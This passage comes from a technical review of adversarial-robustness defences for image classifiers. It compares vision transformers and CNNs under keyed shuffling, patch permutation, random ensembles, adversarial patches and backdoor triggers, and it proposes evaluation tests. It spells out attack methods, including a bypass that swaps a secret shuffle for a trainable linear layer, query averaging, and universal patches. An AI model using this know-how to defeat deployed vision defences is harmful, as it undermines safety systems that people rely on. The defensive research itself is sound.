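The argument extends to other keyed transformations. *Block-Wise Encryption for Reliable Vision Transformer models* (2023) replaces the permutation with any invertible matrix $A$, which the embedding $EA^{-1}$ cancels in the same way. The argument also holds for blocks smaller than an image patch if they divide the patch evenly. A 16 by 16 patch contains sixteen 4 by 4 blocks, and shuffling the values within each block is still one fixed permutation of the patch's 768 values.

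A standard CNN generally can't undo a fixed shuffle just by rearranging its first layer's weights, because its windows overlap and use the same weights everywhere. Take a row of four pixels, $a\,b\,c\,d$, and a filter that looks at two neighbours at a time. If the defender swaps the pixels within each block of two, the row becomes $b\,a\,d\,c$. One window of the original row contained $b$ and $c$, but no window of the shuffled row contains both, so no choice of weights can reproduce the filter's original output. There are exceptions, such as a key that only swaps the colour channels in the same way at every pixel. Later layers may also learn to undo part of the shuffle.

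The important difference is in the first layer, not in attention. ConvMixer is a convolutional network, but it starts by cutting the image into non-overlapping patches, as a ViT does, so its first layer can compensate exactly for a keyed shuffle.

### What training does with the key

A fixed secret permutation can protect a ViT or a ConvMixer only if training ends in a different function. Training that found the exact rearrangement would preserve clean accuracy perfectly but give no protection.

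In practice, training does not seem to find a solution that absorbs the shuffle. MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on shuffled ImageNet pictures. With 4 by 4 blocks, clean accuracy fell 1.7 points, from 85.10% to 83.40%. In AprilPyone and Kiya's ImageNet test with the same block size, a ResNet50 lost 1.3 points, from 73.70% to 72.41%. The two models were trained differently, but the ViT's ability to absorb the shuffle gave it no visible advantage.

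The same three researchers tested ConvMixer in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023). They used 7 by 7 blocks, the size of the network's patches, and retrained only the patch embedding and the final classifier, for a single pass through the data. Clean accuracy fell from 80.15% to 71.98%. Rearranging the weights would not have reduced accuracy, so the loss of about 8 points came from the training, not from a limit of the architecture.

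Both studies tested the keyed networks with AutoAttack, limiting perturbations to 4/255 per pixel. The attacker knew the method, the public pretrained network and the training data, but not the key or the keyed network's own weights. The attacker could therefore either compute perturbations on the plain network or train a copy with a guessed key and attack that. "Low-rank" in the table means fine-tuning that takes less compute and trains only about 1.6% as many weights.

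| Keyed network | Block size | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, attack on plain network (%) | Robust accuracy, attack on guessed-key copy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, full fine-tuning | 4 | 83.40 | 78.76 | 81.45 |
| ViT-B/16, full fine-tuning | 8 | 82.62 | 78.84 | 80.68 |
| ViT-B/16, full fine-tuning | 16 | 82.02 | 78.69 | 79.58 |
| ViT-B/16, low-rank | 4 | 81.12 | 78.44 | 51.56 |
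| ViT-B/16, low-rank | 8 | 79.94 | 78.69 | 7.62 |
| ViT-B/16, low-rank | 16 | 79.71 | 78.96 | 0.73 |
| ConvMixer | 7 | 71.98 | 64.74 | 70.65 |

Perturbations that defeat the plain network mostly fail against the fully fine-tuned ViTs, so these ViTs can't have learned the exact rearrangement. Training therefore produced a different function, as the defence requires.

The low-rank results show that a single test can be misleading. With 16 by 16 blocks, the keyed ViT kept nearly all its accuracy against perturbations from the plain network, but perturbations from a copy with a wrong key reduced its accuracy to 0.73%. The researchers suspect that the low-rank embedding doesn't fully capture the shuffle. The exact rearrangement would change nearly the whole embedding matrix, which a low-rank update can't do. Perhaps networks with different keys then rely on the same few coarse features, so a perturbation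 made for one also works on another.

### Several secret embeddings at once

A defender can also combine keys with fresh randomness. The ConvMixer study trained up to five secret patch embeddings, each with its own key and classifier, with one shared network. For each query, the system picks a key at random and uses the matching embedding and classifier. With five keys, clean accuracy was 71.55%, almost the same as with one.

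Because this brings back random draws, MaungMaung and colleagues tried an averaging attack, in which the attacker trains embeddings with guessed keys and averages over them. Against the five-key system, the attack succeeded on 8.46% of images with one guessed embedding, 10.93% with three and 14.77% with five. These rates are low, but they were still rising at five embeddings, the most tested, so five may be too few to show how well the defence holds up.

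### How much the key itself contributes

Two separately trained networks often have different weaknesses even without a key. Measuring what a key adds therefore requires comparing the keyed network with an unkeyed one that the attacker also hasn't seen.

In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models*, Tanaka, Echizen and Kiya (2022) computed perturbations on a plain ResNet18 and tested them on other networks, using CIFAR-10 and a limit of 8/255. The strongest attack left keyed ResNet18s with an accuracy of 2.71% for $M=4$, 6.25% for $M=8$ and 41.84% for $M=16$. It left an ordinary VGG16 with 43.39% and an ordinary ViT with 68.92%. In this rough comparison, changing the architecture without any secret protected at least as well as the best of these keys.

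The test somewhat disadvantages small blocks because Tanaka and colleagues enlarged the images from 32 to 224 pixels, which means a block of 4 by 4 pixels covers less than one original pixel. Values of the same colour are nearly equal within such a block, so the shuffle does little more than mix the colours. This may be why perturbations from the plain network still worked so well.

Measured robustness also depends on the choice of attack. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) trained a keyed WideResNet, a wider version of ResNet, on CIFAR-10 images at their original size, with 4 by 4 blocks. It kept 85.78% accuracy against perturbations that AutoAttack had computed on an ordinary network, but only 69.17% against those from PGD. AutoAttack is the stronger attack when aimed directly at a network, yet its perturbations transferred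 less well. The high robust accuracies of the keyed ViTs were measured with AutoAttack perturbations computed on other networks, so they may be too high.

### An attack that bypasses the secret step

Rusu and colleagues then broke the keyed WideResNet completely under AprilPyone and Kiya's threat model, in which the attacker has the network's weights and training data but not the key.

Their attack avoids searching for the key. It removes the secret shuffle and puts a single trainable linear layer in its place. The attacker keeps the classifier's weights fixed and trains only the new layer, on ordinary labelled images, until the combination classifies them correctly. This gives the attacker a working substitute for the keyed system, with usable gradients. If $h$ is the new layer and $f$ the fixed classifier, the attacker solves

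$$\min_h\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[L(f(h(x)),\,y)\big]$$

and then runs a standard gradient attack on $f(h(x))$. The resulting perturbations also fooled the real system. Its clean accuracy was 97.03%, and its robust accuracy fell to 0%, where earlier attacks with a guessed key had hardly succeeded at all.

The attack works because a shuffle is a linear operation, so a single linear layer can replace it. The huge number of possible keys doesn't prevent the attack, because gradient descent improves the layer gradually instead of testing keys one by one. Rusu and colleagues attacked only a CNN, but the method doesn't depend on convolutions. A ViT should be at least as easy to attack, because its first layer is linear too.

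Rusu and colleagues proposed a keyed defence that replaces the shuffle with a more complicated, non-linear encoding of the image. Its accuracy was 93.08% on clean images and 35.32% against the bypass attack, and they did not claim it was robust.

Later keyed defences mostly avoid the bypass attack by assuming a weaker attacker. In the ViT and ConvMixer studies of 2023, the attacker doesn't have the keyed network's weights, which the attack requires. That assumption is reasonable for an online service that keeps its model private, but less so for a model on a phone or in a car, where MaungMaung and colleagues propose using their keyed ViTs. Each device would have its own key, so that breaking one device doesn't break the others.

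### Query attacks and random ensembles

Fixing the key also removes the main benefit of randomness. The system always returns the same scores for the same picture, so a query attacker can compare the scores of two images without noise and doesn't need to know that a key exists.

Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024), in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, tested a ViT with a secret key on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255. Square Attack, which only queries the model, reduced its accuracy from 97.69% to 0.43%, no better than the 0.85% of a ViT without a key. The keyed ViT kept 93.78% accuracy against a gradient attack by someone without the key, but that attack was probably too weak, since the query attack was far more successful.

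Their remedy brings randomness back. They trained four ViTs with different keys, and for each query the system averages the outputs of three or all four models, chosen at random.

| System on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under Square Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One keyed ViT | 97.69 | 0.43 |
| Four keyed ViTs, always all four | 98.27 | 1.54 |
| Four keyed ViTs, random selection | 98.20 | 76.50 |
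| Five keyed ViTs, random selection | 98.23 | 80.08 |

On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, random selection among four ViTs raised accuracy under Square Attack from 7.37% to 67.01%. Clean accuracy was 79.75%. Under a gradient attack on CIFAR-10, the ensemble was still 95.65% accurate when the attacker knew one of the four keys, but accuracy fell to 27.86% with two known keys and 0.26% with all four.

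Nearly all the protection against Square Attack therefore comes from the random selection, since the four keys without it give 1.54%. This makes the defence vulnerable to averaging again. There are only five possible selections with four networks and 16 with five. If every network is equally likely to be chosen, the average score over many queries is the score of the full ensemble, which Square Attack defeats almost every time. Iijima and colleagues report no test in which the attacker averages repeated queries, although such an attacker would need neither the keys nor the weights.

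The random ensemble seems to be among the most recent keyed shuffling defences, and neither it nor the keyed ViTs of 2023 has a published test against the bypass attack. Such a test would be simple to run on a ViT. The evaluator would give the attacker the keyed weights, train a linear layer in place of the shuffle, and compare the result with an unkeyed ViT fine-tuned in the same way.

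## Whether adversarial perturbations are local

A permutation moves the attacker's changes along with the picture, whether the defender uses one secret permutation or draws a new one for each query. A perturbation would survive the move if it worked equally well anywhere, but not if it depended on its exact position. Gu and colleagues suggested this kind of difference to explain why patch permutation protected their ViTs but not a ResNet.

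They conjecture that "the defense pattern of a patch is local" and still works after the patch moves, but their wording is unclear. Taken literally, a defence pattern that keeps working would help the defender, which is the opposite of what they observed. They probably meant the attacker's pattern. A ResNet responds to that pattern wherever it is in the image, so shuffling doesn't remove its effect. But the sentence could also refer to the patterns a ResNet uses to recognise ordinary objects. In that case, shuffling would hardly change the scores, and the attacker would get steady measurements.

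### Surviving a shuffle and disturbing the search

The conjecture conflates whether a finished perturbation still fools the network after shuffling with whether shuffling stops an attacker from finding a perturbation at all.

A short calculation separates them. Let $\pi$ be a random shuffle of the image patches and $m$ the margin, as before. The effect of a perturbation $\delta$ under that shuffle is

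$$e_\pi(\delta) = m(\pi x) - m(\pi(x+\delta))$$

A perturbation is local if this number is about the same for every shuffle. Now suppose a query attacker compares two perturbations, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, and the defender draws a new shuffle for each query. The attacker measures

$$m(\pi_2(x+\delta_2)) - m(\pi_1(x+\delta_1)) = \big[e_{\pi_1}(\delta_1)-e_{\pi_2}(\delta_2)\big] + \big[m(\pi_2 x)-m(\pi_1 x)\big]$$

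The first bracket contains the comparison the attacker wants, and the second is an error that would appear even on the untouched photograph. Locality keeps the first bracket steady but doesn't affect the second, so a local perturbation can still be hard to find if shuffling makes the untouched photograph's scores fluctuate. Locality alone therefore can't explain the ResNet result, because the ResNet's scores would also have to stay fairly steady under shuffling.

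The 2023 experiment tested only whether shuffling disrupts the search for a perturbation. Gu and colleagues ran Square Attack against a network that was already shuffling image patches and counted how often the attack succeeded. They didn't test whether perturbations completed on an ordinary network would still work after shuffling. Such perturbations might well have survived, even on a ViT, because the defence left at least 90% of the patches in place.

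### One adversarial patch on matched networks

The closest evidence on whether perturbations survive comes from adversarial patches, which a researcher can move without moving the rest of the picture. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) compared the effects of these patches on transformers and ResNets in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* Jindong Gu is the first author of both this study and the 2023 one.

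They took unusual care over training because they had found that small training choices can change robustness a great deal. In one test, they trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with weight standardisation, which rescales a layer's weights. Adding group normalisation, which rescales the layer's outputs, raised the success rate of an adversarial patch from 51.3% to 71.1%, while clean accuracy hardly changed.

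For the main comparison, they therefore trained each ResNet with the same settings as a transformer of roughly similar size. DeiT-small (22 million parameters) reached a clean accuracy of 79.85%, and ResNet50 (25 million) reached 78.79%. The smaller pair is less evenly matched. DeiT-tiny (5 million) reached 72.18%, and ResNet18 (12 million) reached 69.39%.

The attacker could change the pixels in one or more 16 by 16 pixel squares to any values, and each square covered exactly one of the transformer's image patches. For comparison, Gu, Tresp and Qin also applied natural corruptions, such as noise and blur, to randomly chosen patches. The table gives the fooling rate, which is the percentage of images that a network misclassified, out of those that both networks in the pair had classified correctly.

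| Network | 1 adversarial patch | 2 adversarial patches | 4 adversarial patches | 32 corrupted patches | 96 corrupted patches | All 196 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 30.6 | 59.3 | 87.2 | 3.7 | 18.2 | 49.8 |
| DeiT-small | 61.5 | 95.4 | 100 | 1.8 | 7.4 | 38.9 |
| ResNet18 | 39.4 | 73.8 | 96.1 | 6.8 | 31.6 | 61.3 |
| DeiT-tiny | 63.3 | 95.8 | 100 | 6.4 | 14.6 | 55.9 |

A single adversarial patch, covering half a percent of the picture, fools DeiT-small twice as often as ResNet50. Natural corruption has the opposite ranking.

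Gu, Tresp and Qin attribute both results to attention. A transformer can give a damaged image patch little weight, but an attacker can design a patch that draws weight from across the image. In DeiT-small, the pixel with the largest gradient fell inside the adversarial patch 8.3% of the time, compared with 0.17% in ResNet50. Flattening the attention weights made DeiT harder to fool, which supports this explanation. Results from MLP-Mixer also support it. This network cuts the image into the same squares but has no attention, and an adversarial patch fooled it on only 31.36% of images, about the same as ResNet50.

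The fooling rate was similar at all 196 positions on DeiT-tiny, while on ResNet18 the successful positions clustered in the centre. This difference comes from the architecture, not from the tendency of photographs to show their subject in the middle. When the test was repeated with selected images, ResNet18's successful positions stayed in the centre even if the objects were in the corners, and DeiT-tiny's fooling rate stayed uniform even if the objects were in the centre. A likely reason is that central pixels influence more of a ResNet's internal values than pixels near the edge do.

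This counts somewhat against the conjecture, since a shuffle that moved an attacker's pattern from the centre to a corner would weaken it on a ResNet. But the attacker optimised a new patch for each position, so the maps show only where an attack can succeed, not whether a patch optimised for one position still works in another.

### Moving a finished adversarial patch

Gu, Tresp and Qin optimised an adversarial patch at one position, moved it without changing its pixels, and measured the fooling rate again. Moving it by 16 or 32 pixels aligns it exactly with another image patch, while moving it by one pixel leaves it across a boundary between image patches.

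| Move | ResNet50 | DeiT-small | ResNet18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel along one axis | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 16 pixels along the same axis | 0.31 | 8.43 | 0.46 | 29.15 |
| 32 pixels along the same axis | 0.48 | 4.26 | 0.56 | 18.19 |
| 16 pixels along both axes | 0.35 | 4.97 | 0.49 | 21.23 |

Moving the patch removes nearly all its effect on the ResNets, regardless of its new position. On the transformers, it keeps some of its effect if it is aligned with the grid, but almost none if it is one pixel out of alignment. Patterns that still work after being moved are more common on the transformers, which is the opposite of what the conjecture predicts.

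Gu, Tresp and Qin describe an aligned patch as still "highly effective" after it is moved 16 pixels. That seems too strong for DeiT-small, where the move cuts the fooling rate from 61.5% to 8.43%, and a 32-pixel move cuts it to roughly half of that. A random shuffle usually moves an image patch much further than 32 pixels.

Larger adversarial patches show the same contrast. After a 16-pixel move, squares of 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the picture, fooled DeiT-small 34.5% of the time and ResNet50 5.75% of the time. After a 4-pixel move, the rates were 5.25% and 6.25%, so the transformer's disadvantage vanished once the square was off the grid. Pasting ResNet50's square onto a different photograph fooled the network 8.1% of the time, so moving it slightly within its own photograph weakened the attack at least as much as changing the photograph.

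The ResNet figures are surprising for a network whose filters use the same weights everywhere. Part of the explanation could be that a ResNet shrinks its grid in steps, so its features don't shift smoothly when the picture shifts by one pixel. But ResNet50 shrinks the grid by a factor of 32 in total, so a shift of exactly 32 pixels moves the last feature map by one position. Apart from effects at the edges, an isolated patch would then produce the same features, and the final averaging ignores where they are. Yet the fooling rate was only 0.48%. The picture around the patch had changed, so the attack seems to depend on the combination of the patch and its surroundings, which shuffling also changes.

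These results have two limitations. When a defender shuffles a picture, the attacker's changes move with the piece of photograph underneath them, whereas these adversarial patches covered a new piece. Fooling rates also record only labels, so a patch that barely pushes the network over the boundary will fail after losing a small part of its effect, and would look less local than it is.

### Perturbations made to work anywhere

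An attacker who optimises a perturbation for one position has no reason to expect it to work in another. Optimising over many positions can produce a perturbation that works across positions, even on a network with a strict grid.

The DeiT-small results show that misalignment makes a patch ineffective if it was optimised for another alignment, but only moderately weakens an attack optimised for the off-grid position. A finished patch that moved by one pixel fooled the model 0.27% of the time. When Gu, Tresp and Qin instead optimised the patch at a random position, usually off the grid, the rate was 47.9%, compared with 61.5% for an aligned patch. The 47.9% rate was still higher than the rate for the ResNet.

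Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, trained a single adversarial patch to work on any photograph at any position. A small network generated the patch, a program pasted it at random positions, and the victim network's outputs guided the training. The attack counted as successful only if the victim network output one particular wrong label.

| Width of the square adversarial patch | Success on ViT-B/16 (%) | Success on ViT-L/16 (%) | Success on Swin-B/16 (%) |
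|---|---|---|---|
| 48 pixels | 6.7 | 2.7 | 59.5 |
| 64 pixels | 69.6 | 64.3 | 96.8 |
| 80 pixels | 97.1 | 88.7 | 99.6 |

The grid probably explains part of the steep rise with size. An 80-pixel square covers at least 16 complete image patches wherever it lies, while a 48-pixel square may cover only four. An attack on a transformer can therefore succeed without being aligned to the grid, although this took an adversarial patch that covered about 13% of the picture.

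Patterns like these can also work across architectures. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested adversarial patches designed for CNN-based object detectors on transformer classifiers. The patches succeeded on 40.04% of images against one ViT, 65.17% against a model from the recent DINOv3 family, and 99.97% against an older DINO model. The small patches that Gu, Tresp and Qin optimised for single images hardly transferred, and those made on ResNet50 fooled DeiT-small 0.3% of the time.

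A perturbation's locality depends on how the attacker made it as well as on the network. Gu, Tresp and Qin optimised adversarial patches over many images and positions, and recognisable parts of the target object appeared in the patches on both ResNet and DeiT. A classifier should respond to an object part wherever it appears. An attacker who averages over random shuffles also pushes the perturbation towards patterns that work in many positions, because only changes that work under most shuffles lower the average margin.

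### Random shifts against whole-image perturbations

Query attacks such as Square Attack usually spread small changes over the whole picture, so their perturbations might depend less on the grid than a single adversarial patch does. PatchShift, the random-shift defence from *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, gives some evidence on this. Gu, Tresp and Qin found that a small shift disarms an adversarial patch, and PatchShift applies this finding to perturbations that change every pixel by up to 8/255.

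The detector in that study cuts each image into 14 by 14 pixel patches and compares their features with those of a few defect-free products. PatchShift makes eight versions of the image. It leaves one unshifted and crops 0 to 7 rows from the top and 0 to 7 columns from the left of each of the others. The detector scores every version, and PatchShift takes the median score at each position because a few shifts may leave the perturbation partly aligned, and those extreme scores would distort an average.

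Shifting alone helped only modestly. On one dataset, the undefended detector under attack ranked a faulty product above a sound one 25.8% of the time, well below chance. PatchShift raised this to 53.7%. A small network that cleans up the features reached 78.4% without any shifting, and the two together reached 76.2%. Shifting was more useful for locating the fault in the picture. It raised the standard score from 11.3% to 40.1% on its own, and from 52.8% to 64.4% when added to the cleaning network.

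Misalignment with the grid therefore seems to weaken perturbations of the whole image without making them harmless. Some of the gain may come from combining eight views and smoothing the result rather than from the shifts. The study also has no CNN for comparison.

Shifting an image by a few pixels keeps neighbouring pixels together but changes which ones share a token, while patch permutation keeps each token's contents intact and changes what surrounds them. In tests by Gu, Tresp and Qin, adversarial patches against transformers stayed much more effective when moved by a whole image patch than by one pixel. If whole-image perturbations behave similarly, patch permutation disrupts a finished attack on a ViT less than a small shift does.

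Newer vision-language models also depend on the patch grid, even without an attack. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) describes sharp, regularly spaced drops in their accuracy when the edges in a test image line up with the grid.

### Planted triggers under shuffling and dropping

Backdoor attacks offer another test of locality. The attacker contaminates the training data so that the network learns to give a label of the attacker's choice whenever a certain trigger appears, and behaves normally otherwise. In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in transformers and CNNs, then shuffled or dropped parts of the test images.

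One kind of trigger occupies a small spot, such as a square in the bottom right corner, and the other blends into the whole picture, for example as a faint reflection. Without any defence, both kinds worked on both architectures, with success rates above 95% on the transformers.

Shuffling sharply reduced a ViT's clean accuracy, but blended triggers still worked nearly as often as before. The gap between clean accuracy and trigger success was smaller on the CNNs. For small triggers, Doan and colleagues dropped parts of the picture instead. The ViT still classified clean images well, even with almost half of the content missing on two of the three datasets, but the triggers soon stopped working. CNNs lost clean accuracy faster, and the triggers remained more effective on them.

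Doan and colleagues used these differences to build a detector. It repeatedly drops and shuffles an image's patches and counts how often each changes the predicted label. It flags the image if dropping changes the label unusually often, which suggests a small trigger, or if shuffling changes it unusually rarely, which suggests a blended one. The thresholds come from a set of clean images. Each pair in the table gives the percentage of triggered images that the detector caught, then the percentage of clean images that it correctly left alone. BiT is a large ResNet with extensive pretraining, and GTSRB is a dataset of traffic sign images.

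| Trigger | Dataset | ViT | BiT | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | CIFAR-10 | 90.1 / 99.5 | 90.0 / 87.7 | 88.8 / 89.3 |
| Small square | GTSRB | 94.9 / 98.8 | 93.9 / 92.9 | 93.8 / 90.0 |
| Small square | TinyImageNet | 95.8 / 64.8 | 98.6 / 42.6 | 99.0 / 56.5 |
| Blended reflection | CIFAR-10 | 90.0 / 83.2 | 79.1 / 66.9 | 48.9 / 89.3 |
| Blended reflection | GTSRB | 84.1 / 95.6 | 83.3 / 92.1 | 80.2 / 96.6 |
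| Blended reflection | TinyImageNet | 90.9 / 87.7 | 5.1 / 98.9 | 12.0 / 96.0 |

For small triggers, the detector catches about as many on CNNs as on the ViT, because dropping works by removing the trigger, and the chance of doing so doesn't depend on the architecture. If the trigger lies inside one square and the defender randomly drops 10% of the squares, at least one of 20 trials will remove it 88% of the time. The detector raises fewer false alarms on the ViT, because the ViT tolerates missing pieces better. Even so, it wrongly flagged about 35% of clean images on TinyImageNet.

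The results for blended triggers are more directly relevant to the conjecture. On TinyImageNet, the detector caught 90.9% of these triggers on the ViT and 5.1% on BiT, so on BiT the labels of triggered images were rarely more stable under shuffling than those of clean images. If "local" means that a pattern keeps its effect when its pieces move, the blended triggers were more local on the transformer. Doan and colleagues suggest that ViTs learn to recognise a trigger wherever its parts are.

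Planted triggers are weaker evidence about adversarial examples, however, because training teaches the network to respond to them. The same trigger appears on many different photographs, always with the same label, so the network learns to respond to it regardless of the rest of the picture. An ordinary adversarial perturbation exploits weaknesses in a network that nobody has tampered with, and the attacker usually fits it to one photograph. A blended reflection also puts some of the trigger into almost every image patch. A network that has seen these pieces thousands of times might respond to any one of them, whereas an adversarial perturbation may need its pieces to work together.

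### How concentrated the perturbation is

Results for single adversarial patches can't be assumed to hold for thin perturbations of the whole image, because which architecture is more robust depends on the form of the attack. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) let the attacker change 0.5% of an image's pixels and varied how many image patches those pixels could come from. When they all came from one image patch, DeiT-S kept 7.89% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 24.00%. When they could come from anywhere in the image, DeiT-S kept 3.57% and ResNet-50 kept 0.16%.

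Which model is more robust also depends on the strength of each change. With one image patch under attack and a limit of 8/255 per pixel, DeiT-S kept 66.83% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51.16%. At 128/255, ResNet-50 did better, with 24.64% against 14.50% for DeiT-S. Fu and colleagues conclude that transformers do worse than CNNs against dense, strong changes but better against sparse or faint ones.

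Gu, Tresp and Qin found a different ranking at the same limit of 8/255. A faint adversarial patch fooled DeiT-small on 4.1% of images and ResNet50 on 2.9%. Fu and colleagues used the standard pretrained networks and attacked the most influential patch, whereas Gu, Tresp and Qin matched the two networks' training and didn't select the patch's position. The ranking under faint attacks may therefore depend as much on training and the choice of patch position as on architecture.

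In the matched comparison, one faint patch very rarely fools either network, so a successful whole-image perturbation must usually build up its effect across many patches. Shuffling a tenth of the patches should then leave most finished perturbations strong enough to work, provided the attack had some margin.

### Frequency content and repeated patterns

Fine patterns also survive cutting and rearranging better than coarse ones. An image is a sum of waves, and a wave that repeats $f$ times across a 224-pixel picture has a wavelength of $224/f$ pixels. A wave that repeats 14 times has a wavelength of 16 pixels, the width of an image patch. Finer waves fit inside a patch and stay mostly intact when it moves, but shuffling breaks up coarser waves because they extend over several patches.

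In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) filtered images by frequency before classifying them. Accuracy fell faster for the CNNs than for the ViTs when fine detail was removed, and fell fastest for the ViTs when coarse structure was removed. If attackers exploit the frequencies that a network relies on, perturbations of a CNN should be finer than those of a ViT and survive shuffling better, as the conjecture predicts. But Benz and colleagues filtered ordinary images, not perturbations. Also, a fine pattern that stays intact inside its patch can still lose its effect in new surroundings, as the moved adversarial patches did on ResNet50.

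They also ran a small experiment that illustrates the conjecture. They trained three small networks to tell apart just two images, one with a vertical black stripe in the centre and one with a horizontal stripe, and then computed adversarial perturbations for each network. On a fully connected network, which has a separate weight for every pixel, the perturbation was mainly a single stripe in the centre. On a CNN, stripes of the other class appeared all over the picture. The CNN had learned to recognise a stripe anywhere, so the attacker could add evidence anywhere and needed a perturbation only half as large (an overall length of 12.55, compared with 25.06).

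Repeated stripes like these would probably survive shuffling. The ViT's perturbation consisted of square tiles instead, probably because the network cuts the picture into square patches. Tiles that match those patches would also stay whole when the patches are shuffled. Benz and colleagues found similar tiles when they computed universal perturbations for full-size ViTs. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network on many photographs. The visual evidence therefore gives no clear reason to expect shuffling to damage a ViT's perturbations more than a CNN's. Benz and colleagues themselves call the link between shift-invariance and vulnerability vague, and their stripe experiment has only two images.

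### Permuting features to make attacks transfer

Transfer attacks offer indirect evidence about perturbations that cover the whole image. Perturbations made on a CNN usually fail on transformers. In *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks*, Wu and Luo (2025) made them transfer better by randomly rearranging values inside the CNN's feature maps during the attack.

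Wu and Luo computed perturbations on a ResNet-50 with a limit of 8/255 and tested them on 14 other networks. The plain attack fooled ViT-B on 4.38% of images. When they shuffled positions within some feature maps completely at random, the rate rose to 16.39%. When they swapped a value only with one of its four neighbours, the rate reached 25.38%. The average over all 14 networks was 18.99% for the plain attack, 37.70% with random shuffling and 45.59% with neighbour swaps.

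The large gains from forcing perturbations to tolerate rearrangement suggest that ordinary CNN perturbations depend on how the network's features are arranged, which again counts against the conjecture. If they already worked regardless of arrangement, the gains should have been small. Because the attack drew new permutations as it ran, the gains also show that an attacker can find perturbations that tolerate such changes.

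Wu and Luo instead attribute the gains to permutation connecting distant parts of the image, which they think makes the CNN behave more like a transformer. This fits poorly with their own results, because swapping neighbours moves values the shortest distance and works best. The comparison isn't exact, though, since the two methods used different layers and permuted different shares of the feature maps. Wu and Luo also mention a simpler possibility, that random changes make the CNN act like a collection of slightly different networks and stop the perturbation from overfitting to one of them. If so, the experiment is better evidence about overfitting than about locality. It also permutes single values inside the network rather than image patches, and doesn't measure whether a perturbation survives a shuffle.

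### A test that would decide the question

The published evidence leans against the conjecture, but none of it comes from the case the conjecture describes, in which a ResNet and a ViT classify images that have a faint perturbation throughout and whose patches have been permuted. A direct test would be fairly easy to run. It needs a CNN and a ViT with the same training and similar clean accuracy, such as the ResNet50 and DeiT-small that Gu, Tresp and Qin trained.

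The networks being compared must be trained the same way, because training changes how they handle shuffled images. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023) reports a gap of more than 20% on images with shuffled patches between two ConvNeXt networks (a modern type of CNN) that differed only in training method. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that ordinary CNNs remained confident about shuffled images, while adversarially trained ones lost much of their confidence.

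The evaluator would rearrange patches of pixels in the image before giving it to either network, using the same permutations for both and increasing the number of shuffled patches from two to all 196. Three measurements at each level would distinguish between the possible explanations.

Survival comes first. The evaluator computes a perturbation on each unshuffled network, keeps those that succeed, and shuffles the attacked pictures. The survival rate is

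$$S = P\big(f(\pi(x+\delta)) \neq y \;\big|\; f(x+\delta)\neq y,\; f(\pi x)=y\big)$$

The condition $f(\pi x)=y$ excludes pictures that the network misclassifies after shuffling even without an attack. Recording the change in the margin as well as the label would distinguish a perturbation that narrowly fails from one that has lost all its effect. It would also help to shuffle only the perturbation, giving $x+\pi\delta$. If the perturbation still fails, its own arrangement matters. If it fails only when the picture is shuffled too, the cause is how the network processes shuffled pictures.

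Output variance measures how much shuffling disturbs the attack's search. The evaluator shuffles each clean picture many times, computes the standard deviation of its margin, and divides that by the typical change in margin from one attack step. This is the ratio $\sigma/d$ from the averaging calculation, so it also indicates how many queries an attacker would need.

Clean accuracy under the same permutations completes the comparison, and shows how much shuffling a defender could afford on each network.

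If the conjecture is right, finished perturbations will survive clearly more often on the ResNet than on the ViT. If survival is similar but $\sigma/d$ is much smaller on the ResNet at equal clean accuracy, then shuffling failed there because it gave the attacker steadier measurements. If $\sigma/d$ is also similar, the remaining possible explanation is that the ResNet loses too much clean accuracy before the shuffling is strong enough to protect it. The evaluator could then repeat the survival test with perturbations optimised over random shuffles, since an attacker who knows about the defence would use those.

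## What shuffling costs each architecture, and how much is due to training

A defender can use a random change only if the network still classifies ordinary images correctly afterwards. Gu and colleagues reported that patch permutation did not reduce their ViT-small's clean accuracy, but they gave no figure for the ResNet. Other researchers have measured how much shuffling and dropping reduce each kind of network's accuracy, usually with much heavier shuffles and no attacker.

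### Seams in a shuffled picture

A full shuffle keeps each 16 by 16 square intact but puts it next to different squares. A filter whose window crosses a seam, the line where two squares meet, combines pixels from unrelated parts of the photograph and may respond to an edge that belongs to no object.

Along one axis, a window $w$ pixels wide can start at 16 positions relative to the patch grid, and $w-1$ of them make it cross a seam. A window avoids every seam only if it avoids them on both axes. Ignoring the outer border, the share of windows that straddle a seam is therefore

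$$1-\left(\frac{17-w}{16}\right)^2$$

This gives the share of windows that straddle a seam as 23.4% for 3 by 3 windows and 60.9% for the 7 by 7 windows in a ResNet's first layer. The 7 by 7 windows move two pixels at a time, which doesn't change their share. The share rises deeper in the network. A ResNet halves its grid twice before its first 3 by 3 filters, so each image patch is only 4 values wide there, and 75% of the windows straddle a seam. After one more halving, all of them do.

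Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* that a ViT's patch embedding is a convolution whose window and step are both exactly one patch wide. If the shuffled squares match those patches, no window straddles a seam between squares.

These figures are for a full shuffle, but Gu and colleagues moved at most a tenth of the patches. Moving 20 of the 196 patches would put a false seam in about 14% of the 7 by 7 windows and 5% of the 3 by 3 windows. A ResNet should therefore lose much less accuracy under their defence than in most of the experiments below.

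### What a vision transformer still loses

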